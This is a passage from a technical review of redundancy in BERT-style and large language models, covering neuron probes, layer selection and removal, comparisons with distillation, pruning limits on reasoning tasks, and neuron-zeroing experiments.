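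XLNet's accuracy drops most on SST-2, from 92.4% to 87.5%, or about 43 more errors in 872 examples. Most of the loss comes from layer selection, which stopped at layer 5, although layer 7 is the lowest that passes the 1% rule on the evaluation data. Dalvi and colleagues tuned the procedure on held-out training data. Most SST-2 training examples are phrases cut from reviews, while the evaluation examples are whole sentences, which may explain why layer 5 was accurate enough in tuning but not in evaluation.

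On RTE, BERT keeps all its layers, so the drop from 69.3% to 65.7% comes from cutting the features to 30. Selecting neurons by ranking them across the whole network had kept 320 for this task. The held-out data for RTE contains at most about 250 sentence pairs, so a 1% tolerance amounts to one or two pairs, which is too few to choose a feature set reliably. Noise can also make the procedure look better than it is. XLNet's gain of 2.5 points on MRPC amounts to only about ten pairs.

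### Few layers with many features, or the reverse

These are the averages for each group of tasks, calculated from the results above. (The paper's own summary table has the headings for the two groups swapped.)

| Model and tasks | Layers kept | Features | Oracle | After layer selection | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 5.3 | 425 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| XLNet, word-level | 2.5 | 400 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
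| BERT, sentence-level | 11.6 | 89 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| XLNet, sentence-level | 8.1 | 143 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 84.0 |

Sentence-level tasks need more layers than word-level tasks but fewer features. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that neurons in higher layers are richer and better tuned to the task, so fewer are enough. The researchers propose models with fewer neurons in the higher layers.

However, the pattern appears only when comparing the two groups, which also differ in whether the model was fine-tuned. Among BERT's word-level tasks, part-of-speech tagging needs the fewest features and ties for the fewest layers, while chunking needs twice as many features and more than twice as many layers. If depth made neurons richer, chunking should need fewer features than part-of-speech tagging. As with the minimal sets, fine-tuning is a simpler explanation.

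### One layer instead of a stack

Layer selection keeps the lower layers as features because the network has to compute them anyway. But a probe that uses only the highest layer kept often does better than one that uses all the kept layers. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's layer 2 alone scores 95.3% with 768 features, compared with 94.8% for all 2,304 features from the kept layers and 93.9% for the final set of 300.

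The averages show the same thing for the final classifiers:

| Model and tasks | Highest kept layer alone (768 features) | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| XLNet, word-level | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| BERT, sentence-level | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| XLNet, sentence-level | 84.6 | 84.0 |

Both options run the same number of blocks, so clustering and ranking only make the classifier smaller, and they lower accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points. A better-regularized probe might achieve higher accuracy with the stacked layers.

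Testing layers one at a time could also let the network stop sooner. The procedure runs seven of BERT's blocks for CCG supertagging and six for chunking, although layer 4 alone passes the 1% rule for both. Using single layers would reduce the average for BERT's word-level tasks from 4.25 blocks to 3. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the layers were chosen using the evaluation data.

### What becomes faster

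Dalvi and colleagues timed the shortened networks on an Nvidia TITAN X graphics card and averaged three runs. Their speedups are close to what the number of blocks predicts:

| Model and tasks | Blocks run, on average | 12 divided by that average | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 4.25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| XLNet, word-level | 1.5 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, sentence-level | 10.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
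| XLNet, sentence-level | 7.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

XLNet's word-level speedup probably falls short of 8 because fixed overhead, such as looking up embeddings, takes up a larger share of the running time when only one or two blocks run. The captions of the paper's timing charts attribute the larger speedups to the sentence-level tasks, but the block counts support the speedups reported in the text.

The smaller classifier is also faster. On a six-core processor, ten training passes over 100,000 tokens took 10 seconds with the reduced features and 50 seconds with all of them. The difference matters more when there are many labels. BERT's 12 blocks perform about 85 million multiplications per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. The full part-of-speech probe adds 0.4 million, or half a percent, so shrinking it hardly changes the total. The full CCG probe has 1,272 labels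 and adds 12.7 million, so shrinking it is worthwhile.

For sentence-level tasks, clustering and ranking save almost no computation. The user has to fine-tune the whole network first, and a fine-tuned network already ends in a classifier with only 768 inputs. Replacing it with one that has 30 inputs saves about 1,500 multiplications per sentence on a two-label task. Stopping at an earlier layer helps, but it makes BERT only 1.1 times as fast.

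Smaller feature sets save storage if a user keeps the features for later. At four bytes per number, storing all 9,984 features for each of 100,000 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes, while storing 300 takes 120 megabytes. But features chosen for one task may work poorly for another.

### The cost of the search

To run the search, a user has to pass the training text through all 12 blocks of the full network, train the oracle and a probe for each candidate layer, compute the correlations between neurons, and train another probe to rank the neurons. Finding the smallest set of neurons then requires training a new probe for every size tried. Dalvi and colleagues call this last step a brute-force search, although the time for each step grows only linearly with the amount of training text.

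For one small collection of text, the search could easily take more work than it saves. It is worthwhile when the finished classifier will process far more text than the search did. A user could save much of the effort by choosing a layer and skipping the rest of the procedure.

### Models trained on code

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, repeated the procedure on seven models with 9,984 neurons each. They adapted the original experiments' code and kept the same probe penalties. Five of the models were trained on program code, including two that read only from left to right. The other two were BERT and its relative RoBERTa. The researchers concluded that more than 95% of the neurons can be removed without significantly reducing accuracy.

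The table gives the range across the seven models for each task. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for clone detection, which uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Oracle | Features kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tagging | a Java token's type | 74.6 to 88.6 | 49 to 599 | −0.3 to +8.7 |
| Defect detection | whether code has a defect | 48.4 to 66.8 | 9 to 399 | −1.2 to +8.2 |
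| Clone detection | whether two pieces of code do the same thing | 72.3 to 82.8 | 9 to 299 | −0.9 to +5.0 |
| Code search | whether code matches a query | 46.5 to 54.1 | 399 to 499 | −0.3 to +6.8 |

Clone detection is the most convincing case. The oracles do reasonably well, and with CodeBERT, a classifier using 19 features from the first eight layers scores 79.8, compared with 80.5 using all the neurons. As with the GLUE tasks, though, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on clone detection.

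The code search results show very little about redundancy. The task has two labels and every oracle is within about four points of 50%, so there was hardly any performance to lose.

The largest gain in defect detection is probably not real either. RoBERTa's score rises from 48.4% to 56.6% with nine features, all from the embedding layer. Sharma and colleagues represent each program by the vector of its first token. In the embedding layer, that vector is the same for every program, as it is for BERT's [CLS]. The probe must therefore give every program the same label, and 56.6% is presumably the frequency of the more common label.

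Token tagging is a fairer test because the researchers removed repeated tokens and tokens that always have the same label, such as "=". For CodeBERT, this cut accuracy on random labels from 77% to 15%, so the probe could no longer rely much on memorization. But the embedding layer alone was still enough for three of the models. With UniXcoder, using only that layer raised accuracy from 84.0% to 92.8%, probably because the oracle had about 60,000 weights and only 12,000 training examples.

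The clustering step also seems dispensable. In 13 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best result came from layer selection and ranking without clustering. In a thesis that grew out of this work, *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models*, Sharma (2024) added a task from high-performance computing and again found that over 95% of the neurons could be removed.

### Tests of single steps

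Members of the original group have also applied just the ranking step to other models. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) reports that 5% to 10% of the neurons were enough to come within one point of the oracle on three tasks. Durrani and colleagues ranked neurons in ELMo and in a transformer version of it, both much smaller than BERT. ELMo generally needed fewer neurons than the other models and its transformer version needed more, so the number required did not simply follow model size.

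Stopping at an intermediate layer has also worked in newer models. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on single layers to detect unsafe requests and prompt injections, which are attempts to make a chatbot depart from its instructions. Intermediate layers usually did better than the last one. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a classifier with 897 parameters reached an F1 of 0.95 on unsafe requests and 0.98 on prompt injections. The score for unsafe requests may be too high, because the safe and unsafe examples came from different datasets and the classifier could have learned to tell the datasets apart.

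Sawtell and colleagues also suggest running such a classifier while the model generates its answer. Stopping early would then save nothing, because the model has to compute every layer anyway, but the classifier would add almost no computation.

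## Removing whole layers, and the comparison with distillation

A classifier that takes its input from BERT's layer 2 can skip the ten blocks above it, but the two blocks it uses keep their pretrained weights. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) deleted blocks from BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, then fine-tuned the shortened networks so the remaining blocks could adapt. Removing the top six blocks lowered the models' scores by one to three points on average. Three of the four researchers also worked on the redundancy study, and a journal published a later version of the paper in 2023. "Removing layer 5" here means removing the fifth block.

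### Six ways to choose the layers

Sajjad and colleagues tried six rules for choosing what to delete:

| Rule | Reasoning | Layers removed from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Top | upper layers specialize in the pretraining objective | 7–12 |
| Alternate | neighboring layers hold similar information | every other layer |
| Symmetric | layers near the input and the output matter most | 4–9 |
| Bottom | tried for completeness, and expected to fail | 1–6 |
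| Weight-based | layers whose weights vary least matter least | 1, 2, 8, 9, 11, 12 |
| Contribution-based | layers that barely change their input matter least | 3, 5, 8, 9 |

The contribution-based rule uses a similarity threshold, so it doesn't always remove six layers. After a deletion, each remaining layer passes its output directly to the next remaining layer. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole shortened model for three epochs on each of the seven GLUE tasks, and found that more epochs did not help.

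Of the ways to remove six layers, removing the top half worked best and removing the bottom half worked worst. The weight-based rule came second, largely because it tended to remove upper layers. In XLNet it removed layers 7 to 12, the top half. In BERT it also removed layers 1 and 2, and accuracy fell sharply.

Removing only two layers gave less consistent results. Removing layers 9 and 11 reduced performance less than removing 11 and 12, so keeping the last layer helped. Removing the middle pair, 6 and 7, lowered BERT's score by just 0.97 points but lowered XLNet's sharply.

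### Half the layers, most of the accuracy

These are the scores of the full models and the change after removing the top six layers and fine-tuning:

| Task | BERT, 12 layers | Change | XLNet, 12 layers | Change | RoBERTa, 12 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | −2.2 | 93.9 | −1.7 | 92.2 | −0.2 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | −2.9 | 86.0 | −2.5 | 86.4 | −2.0 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | −3.5 | 90.4 | −2.3 | 91.7 | −1.7 |
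| QQP | 91.1 | −0.7 | 90.6 | +0.1 | 90.5 | +0.4 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | −0.3 | 88.0 | −0.6 | 89.9 | −1.0 |
| RTE | 67.9 | −2.9 | 65.7 | 0.0 | 69.0 | −4.3 |
| MRPC | 88.0 | −7.8 | 88.5 | −5.6 | 88.5 | −2.7 |
| Average, all seven | 86.2 | −2.91 | 86.1 | −1.81 | 86.9 | −1.64 |
| Average without RTE and MRPC | 89.5 | −1.93 | 89.8 | −1.40 | 90.1 | −0.90 |

Sajjad and colleagues report average losses of 2.91 points for BERT, 1.81 for XLNet and 0.89 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's figure isn't comparable with the other two because it matches the average without RTE and MRPC, while theirs cover all seven tasks. Over all seven, RoBERTa loses only slightly less than XLNet.

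The shortened BERT has 66 million parameters instead of 110 million, a reduction of 40%. Removing half the blocks doesn't halve the total because the embedding table stays. Inference takes half as long, and fine-tuning runs almost twice as fast.

RTE and MRPC are the noisiest tasks, with only 277 and 408 evaluation examples. BERT gets 188 of the RTE pairs right with all its layers, 174 with ten layers, 188 with eight and 180 with six. Sajjad and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which compares two models' errors on the same examples, and found that even the drop from 188 to 174 was not statistically significant.

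BERT's drop in accuracy on MRPC is harder to attribute to chance. The full model makes 49 errors and the six-layer model makes 81. This difference would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test even if the two models never made the same error, which is the least favorable case. The test accounts for chance in the choice of evaluation examples but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, so the gap could still turn out smaller over repeated runs.

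### Three layers for comparing questions

Some tasks need far fewer than six layers. Sajjad and colleagues split each development set in half. They used one half to find the most top layers they could remove while staying within 1% of the full model, and the other half to measure the loss. On QQP, they could remove nine of XLNet's twelve layers with a loss of 0.60 points. They could remove eight layers from RoBERTa and six from BERT.

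The results differ strikingly from those of the linear probes that Dalvi and colleagues trained on single layers of fully fine-tuned models. The table compares the lowest layer whose probe came within 1% of the oracle with the number of layers a shortened model needed:

| Task | BERT, lowest layer that passes | BERT, layers needed when shortened | XLNet, lowest layer that passes | XLNet, layers needed when shortened |
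|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| MNLI | 11 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| QNLI | 11 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| QQP | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| STS-B | 11 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The reference scores differ a little, but not enough to explain the gap for STS-B. In a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on STS-B, no probe below layer 11 does well enough, yet a five-layer BERT does almost as well as the full model. Fine-tuning trains a network to produce its answer at the top layer, however many layers it has. A weak probe at layer 5 of the full model therefore doesn't show that five layers are too few to learn the task.

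### Similar layers that BERT needed

The contribution-based rule is a direct test of whether similarity predicts which layers a model can do without. For each layer, Sajjad and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its input and output [CLS] vectors, averaged it over the development set, and deleted the layers whose average exceeded a threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Layers removed |
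|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.95 | 3, 5 |
| BERT | 0.925 | 3, 5, 8, 9 |
| XLNet | 0.925 | 9, 10, 11 |
| XLNet | 0.90 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |

The rule worked badly for BERT and quite well for XLNet. Depth explains this pattern better than similarity does. XLNet loses only 0.23 points on average without its top four layers, so a rule that happens to select upper layers will succeed. The rule did badly on BERT because it selected two lower layers, and every model depended most on its lower layers.

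A high cosine similarity also leaves room for a substantial change. If the two vectors have equal length, the distance between them, as a fraction of that length, is

√(2 − 2 · cosine).

At a cosine of 0.925, the layer has moved the vector by 39% of its length. Even at 0.95, the figure is 32%.

Later layers can depend on even a small change. BERT's layer 3 was among the first layers removed, yet the probe's STS-B score jumped at that layer in the full fine-tuned model. The rule also uses only the [CLS] vector, so it can miss a layer that mainly moves information between the other tokens. Sajjad and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that activations depend on the input and the task. They also suggest that a similarity score computed for each task might work better.

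This failure counts against the hypothesis that highly similar layers are redundant, at least if redundant means removable. By CKA, BERT's lower layers are the most similar to their neighbors, but its upper layers are much easier to remove. A lower layer may leave most of its input unchanged and still add something that every later layer uses.

### What distillation adds

Distillation is another way to get a six-layer model. A large model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a smaller model, the student, learns to match those probabilities. If the teacher gives a film review a 70% chance of being positive, the student gets more information than it would from the label "positive" alone.

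In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used a teacher during pretraining so that users could fine-tune the student on any task. Their training loss has terms for predicting missing words, matching the teacher's probabilities, and aligning the student's internal vectors with the teacher's. They report that DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding.

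In patient distillation, the student learns from several of the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output. BERT-of-Theseus gradually replaces the teacher's layers with those of a smaller model. LayerDrop, which does not use distillation, randomly skips layers during pretraining so that the finished model still works when some are removed. Greedy pruning removes layers one at a time according to performance on the task.

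Sajjad and colleagues compared these methods with simply deleting the top six layers. All the models in the table have six layers.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic distillation of BERT | 90.5 | 80.1 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Patient distillation of BERT | 91.3 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 91.8 | 82.1 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| Greedy pruning of BERT | 91.2 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
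| DistilBERT | 90.4 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 87.1 |
| BERT without its top six layers | 90.3 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| RoBERTa trained with LayerDrop | 92.5 | 82.9 | 89.4 | – | – |
| DistilRoBERTa | 92.5 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa without its top six layers | 92.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 88.9 |

BERT without its top six layers averages 87.6 over the five tasks, compared with 87.7 for DistilBERT, 87.9 for BERT-of-Theseus and 87.1 for patient distillation. The shortened RoBERTa does slightly better than DistilRoBERTa on average, and beats the LayerDrop model on two of the three tasks they share. A user who already has BERT can therefore match DistilBERT's accuracy and size without another round of pretraining.

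The scores for QQP may not be comparable. Sajjad and colleagues took the results for basic distillation, patient distillation and BERT-of-Theseus from another paper, and all three are about two points below DistilBERT on QQP. GLUE uses both accuracy and F1 for this task, so the two papers may have reported different measures. Without QQP, the shortened BERT scores about 0.8 points below BERT-of-Theseus and 0.2 below DistilBERT.

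Patient distillation and BERT-of-Theseus both start from BERT's bottom six layers, the same layers that remain after deleting the top half. Comparing either method with deletion therefore mostly shows how much a teacher adds to those six layers, which is less than a point. Sajjad and colleagues note this shared starting point, though they also describe distillation as training a new model from scratch.

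Distilled models can also lose layers. Removing two of DistilBERT's six layers lowers its average score by only 0.75 points, although a gain of seven sentence pairs on RTE makes that average loss smaller. Without RTE and MRPC, the loss is 1.06 points.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Deleting layers from the middle of a network creates a mismatch, because the block after the gap receives vectors unlike those it received in pretraining. Fine-tuning can repair this. Deleting the top layers avoids the problem, because the bottom six blocks still compute exactly what they did before, and only the new output layer has to adapt to taking its input from layer 6.

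In both cases, fine-tuning can adjust all the remaining weights, so the lower layers can learn to perform computations that the upper layers would otherwise have performed. If a six-layer BERT then does well, the upper six layers were replaceable for that task, but they may still have held information that the lower layers lacked.

However, BERT without its bottom six layers does much worse, even with the same fine-tuning. The lower layers evidently contain something from pretraining that fine-tuning on a GLUE training set cannot replace.

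Sajjad and colleagues also fine-tuned the full model first, removed the top six layers and fine-tuned again. On the five larger or more stable tasks, BERT then scored up to 0.4 points lower than when they removed the layers before any fine-tuning. The lower layers either already had whatever the upper layers had learned about the task or could learn it.

ALBERT, a relative of BERT, uses the same weights in all 12 of its layers. Removing six layers saves no memory, but it halves the number of times the model applies those weights. ALBERT then loses 0.8 points on average over five tasks, so the extra six layers contribute a little even though their weights are identical to those of the other six.

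A stricter test of duplication would remove layers without changing the remaining weights. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the resulting models with and without "healing", which meant briefly training a small set of added weights on web text.

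They chose the layers in two ways. One rule removed the block of n layers whose input and output had the smallest angular distance,

d = arccos(cosine similarity) / π.

The other rule ignored similarity and removed the deepest layers except the last. Without healing (retraining), this rule quickly reduced Llama-2-70B to nearly random answers as it removed more layers, while the similarity rule preserved accuracy much longer. After healing, the two rules gave almost the same results.

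Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing mainly repairs the connection between the remaining layers and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. This is plausible when the healing data is general web text, which contains few direct answers to the test questions. It applies less well to BERT, which Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned on the same task they tested it on.

### Narrower layers or fewer layers

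These experiments are also relevant to the design advice of Dalvi and colleagues, who suggested narrowing layers instead of removing them, and making upper layers narrower than lower ones.

The layer-dropping results don't support a general preference for narrowing layers over removing them. Removing half of BERT's layers lowers scores by about two points on the more stable tasks and makes the model twice as fast on ordinary hardware. Narrowing all 12 blocks to reach the same size would require cutting their width from 768 to roughly 540, since the number of weights in a block grows with the square of its width. The model would still run 12 blocks in sequence, which limits the gain in speed.

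MobileBERT, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Google presented in 2020, shows that very narrow layers can work. It has 24 layers, twice as many as BERT-base. Each block shrinks its 512-number input to 128 numbers, does most of its computation at that width, and expands the result again. The model is about a quarter of BERT-base's size and scores within a point of it on GLUE. But it was trained with a specially designed teacher, so its score reflects both its shape and its training. To isolate the effect of shape, a researcher would have to train a narrow, deep student and a wide, shallow one with the same teacher, data and number of parameters.

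The advice to make upper layers narrow has better support in BERT. The best of the six rules, deleting the top six layers, is an extreme version of it, with a width of zero from layer 7 up. However, the order of importance may not be the same in models that generate text. Apple's OpenELM, a family of language models from 2024, uses the opposite shape, with attention and feed-forward parts that are smaller near the input and larger near the output, although the vectors passed between blocks have the same width throughout. OpenELM did well against models of similar size, but those models also differed in data and training, so the comparison doesn't show which shape is better.

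### Large language models can lose layers, but not for every task

Much of the pattern from BERT holds in large language models. Removing early layers hurts performance, but many later layers can be removed with little loss on multiple-choice questions. Performance on arithmetic, mathematics and code is much more sensitive to removing layers.

Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed fairly flat as they removed layers, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as they removed any layers.

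Unlike in BERT, neighboring layers in most of the language models that Gromov and colleagues tested are most similar in the deeper part of the network, except at the very end. Removing similar layers therefore usually means removing deep ones, which helps explain why this rule became standard for language models even though it failed in BERT. Removing the last layer also does more harm in a language model, probably because the model keeps the output layer that was trained on that layer's vectors, whereas BERT gets a new output layer for each task.

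*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a reason why deep layers can often be removed. By skipping individual layers, the researchers found that computations in the second half of the network depended very little on one another. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. But nearly all layers still affected next-token predictions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes and with different training underuse their depth, but warned that some of its measures were unstable.

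In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much lost performance retraining can restore. In most experiments, they removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the pruned model on answers the original model had generated. A Llama model kept about 90% of its score on classification tasks but only 63% on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

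They then made recovery easier by training all the weights of the pruned models on GSM8K problems, again with answers from the original models:

| Model | GSM8K before pruning | Best score after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

The pruned models also did poorly on simple arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only whether the model ranked the right digit first, so it did not have to write out its reasoning. Average accuracy fell to 29% after pruning, and fine-tuning restored only part of the loss. The removed layers evidently performed computations that the remaining layers could not easily replace.

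More training doesn't necessarily close the gap. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half the layers, was distilled from the original model on about 94 billion tokens, but after further fine-tuning it still solved only 23.9% of GSM8K problems. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive rather than conclusive, because Minitron's developers reported stronger results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions.

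### Which layers are dispensable depends on the test

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) searched exhaustively instead of using a rule to choose layers. They divided four language models into groups of two layers, removed every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), and measured the loss of each of the roughly 53,000 pruned models. As with BERT, the most important groups were usually the first ones.

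They also measured how the removal of two groups interacts. Let c(i) be the rise in the model's loss after removing group i. The interaction between groups i and j is

c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j).

If removing either group alone raises the loss by 0.1 but removing both raises it by 0.5, the interaction is 0.3. Su and colleagues found positive interactions between nearby groups, except for the few groups whose removal alone more than doubles perplexity. The interactions shrank with distance and were close to zero beyond about ten layers.

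This would be expected if neighboring layers partly overlap in function. Removing one does little damage because the other can still perform some of the same function, but removing both does a lot. This is arguably better evidence of local redundancy than a heatmap because it comes from the running model. However, the damage from two removals could also compound even if the layers had different functions.

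Because of these interactions, spreading the gaps out was always the best way to remove four or more groups without repair. Removing one continuous block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. But when Su and colleagues repaired each gap with a linear map fitted to reproduce what the missing layers had done, the best choice was one block, or one block and a short separate run. A linear map can evidently replace much of the joint effect of several neighboring layers.

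Removing the best choice of 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers still raised its perplexity from 13.7 to 35.1, even after repair. Choosing the layers by cosine similarity raised it to 94.0. Across the four models, that rule gave perplexities 11% to 189% above the best possible. Usama and Jung got better results by keeping one layer from each group of similar layers, but only if they kept the layer that changed its input most. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the most typical layer instead raised perplexity from 35 to 450, so the similar layers were far from interchangeable.

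The best layers to remove also depend on the measure of performance. When Su and colleagues chose layers by perplexity on Wikipedia text, their method removed middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 24% to 28%, about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of deeper layers instead kept accuracy at 67% and 68%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) likewise found that choosing by perplexity removes continuous stretches of middle and late layers, while choosing by task performance spreads the removals out. It concludes that redundancy depends on the objective and isn't a fixed property of the model.

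Other recent methods also don't rely on similarity alone. *SimDiff* (2026) combines it with measures of how much a layer changes its input, and keeps over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance with a quarter of the layers removed. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that the location of similar layers varies between architectures, so a fixed rule such as "remove the deep layers" won't suit every model.

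### Modern encoders

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) tested layer removal in two encoders and three decoders, always keeping the first three and last three layers. When only a few layers were removed, choosing them at random worked about as well as using more elaborate rules. Of the three rules tested, the one that removed layers because they left each text's nearest neighbors unchanged did worst. One of the encoders, BGE-base, has 12 layers, like BERT-base. The test was mild for this model because, with six layers protected, the largest cut amounted to about one layer.

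Tateno (2026), in *Bekko Embedding*, made much larger cuts to mmBERT-small, a multilingual encoder with 22 384-dimensional layers, numbered from 0. After removing layers, Tateno fine-tuned each model on English search data and scored it on 13 retrieval tasks.

| Layers kept | Number | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| all | 22 | 0.515 |
| 0–11 and 18 | 13 | 0.496 |
| 0–12 | 13 | 0.455 |
| 9–21 | 13 | 0.431 |
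| 0–5 and 18 | 7 | 0.469 |
| 0–6 | 7 | 0.429 |
| 0–2 and 18 | 4 | 0.453 |
| 0–2 and 21 | 4 | 0.456 |
| 18–21 | 4 | 0.413 |
| 0–3 | 4 | 0.333 |

Keeping only the lower layers worked best for BERT, but it isn't the best rule here. Replacing the highest of the early layers with layer 18 improves the score at every size. With four layers, keeping only the top of the network even works better than keeping only the bottom. Sajjad and colleagues found a hint of this in BERT, where removing layers 9 and 11 lowered performance less than removing layers 11 and 12.

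In mmBERT, every third layer attends to the whole text, and the others attend only to nearby words. Tateno suggests that the deep layer, layer 18, helps by handling long-range connections. But the layers it replaces in these comparisons (3, 6 and 12) also attend to the whole text, so the advantage seems to come from what a deep layer learned in pretraining, not just from how far it can attend.

Tateno then trained the 4-layer and 13-layer versions on about 1.1 billion pairs of texts. They scored 56.2 and 57.5 on a multilingual retrieval benchmark, so the nine additional layers added only 1.3 points. The 4-layer model also outscored BGE-M3, an older model with 40 times as many parameters outside the embedding table. Because the 4-layer model was retrained so extensively, its score is better evidence of how well a small network can learn to search than of whether the 18 missing layers had duplicated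 the other four.

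## Removing neurons and attention heads from the running model

To test whether most of the neurons within a layer are dispensable, researchers change the neurons' values, usually to zero, before the next block reads them, and then check the model's own output. Deleting the whole layer can't test this because it removes all 768 neurons together with the block that computes them. Probes can't test it either, because later blocks still read the neurons that a probe ignores. In neuron-deletion experiments, relatives of BERT lost hundreds of neurons from one layer without visible effect, but broke down when they lost two or three particular neurons from every layer.

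### Encoded information and used information

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov compare rankings and also criticize neuron studies because a probe can show that a vector encodes a property, such as gender, that the model may not use when it predicts words. To test whether the model uses a property, they changed neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT, ran the remaining layers, and looked at which words the model predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, and changed only the vectors of words that have the property.

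The researchers first set neurons to zero. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before predictions changed. The order of removal made little difference, even when they reversed a ranking. Since 400 is more than half of 768, they could evidently remove roughly the top or bottom half of a ranking in layer 2 without changing predictions, as long as the other half remained.

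The test was easy, however, because Antverg and Belinkov did not mask any words. The model only had to reproduce a word it could see, and BERT's pretraining rewards it for keeping track of each word's identity. Predicting a hidden word from its context would probably depend on more neurons.

Even this easy task failed when they zeroed 600 to 700 of the layer's neurons, or roughly 80% to 90%. The model then made many errors, most of them meaningless punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues dropped 85% of the neurons from a probe's input, which falls within this range. That figure covers all the layers together, and they chose the neurons differently, but their result doesn't carry over to the running model.

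### Why shifting neurons does more than zeroing them

Antverg and Belinkov also tried pushing neurons toward another value of the property. To change a word from feminine to masculine, they replaced the value hᵢ of each selected neuron with

hᵢ + αᵢ · (masculine average − feminine average),

where the averages are those of neuron i over all masculine and all feminine words. The multiplier αᵢ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked.

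For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons made 49% of the predictions wrong. In 37% of all predictions, the model produced the right word in the wrong gender, which was the intended effect. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking made only 1% of the predictions wrong and never produced the intended error.

Much of this gap comes from how far each method moves a neuron's value. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 on feminine words and −0.5 on masculine ones. Zeroing it changes its value on a typical feminine word by 0.5, to halfway between the two averages. A shift with a multiplier of 8 changes that value by 8, to −7.5, far below its value on any ordinary masculine word.

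Zeroing and shifting also differ in direction. If the averages are 2.5 and 1.5 instead, zeroing lowers the neuron's value for both feminine and masculine words, so it doesn't turn one gender into the other. A shift always moves the value from one group toward the other, and 50 such shifts can add up.

The two results are therefore compatible. Later layers use the selected neurons, since large changes to them alter the gender of the predicted word, but the model can usually do without them because other neurons supply the information it needs. Zeroing is the more relevant test of redundancy. Shifting is better for finding neurons that influence a particular property, though its effectiveness varied by property. In English, shifting 30 neurons in layer 2 put 38% of the predictions in the wrong tense, while shifting 90 produced the wrong grammatical number in only 6%.

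The Gaussian method had chosen the best small sets for probes, but it usually did worst with these shifts, while the ranking by differences between averages usually did best. Antverg and Belinkov take this as evidence that a neuron's usefulness to a probe is not the same as its usefulness to the model. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the ranking by differences. The size of each shift is proportional to the difference between averages, so that ranking selects the neurons that the intervention moves farthest.

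### Two coordinates that BERT depends on

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found neurons whose removal harms the running model. In BERT-base, the learned scale γ and shift β of the layer normalization that ends each block were both far from their usual values at coordinates 308 and 381 in at least half of the layers. Setting γ and β to zero at a coordinate makes the layer normalization's output there zero for every token.

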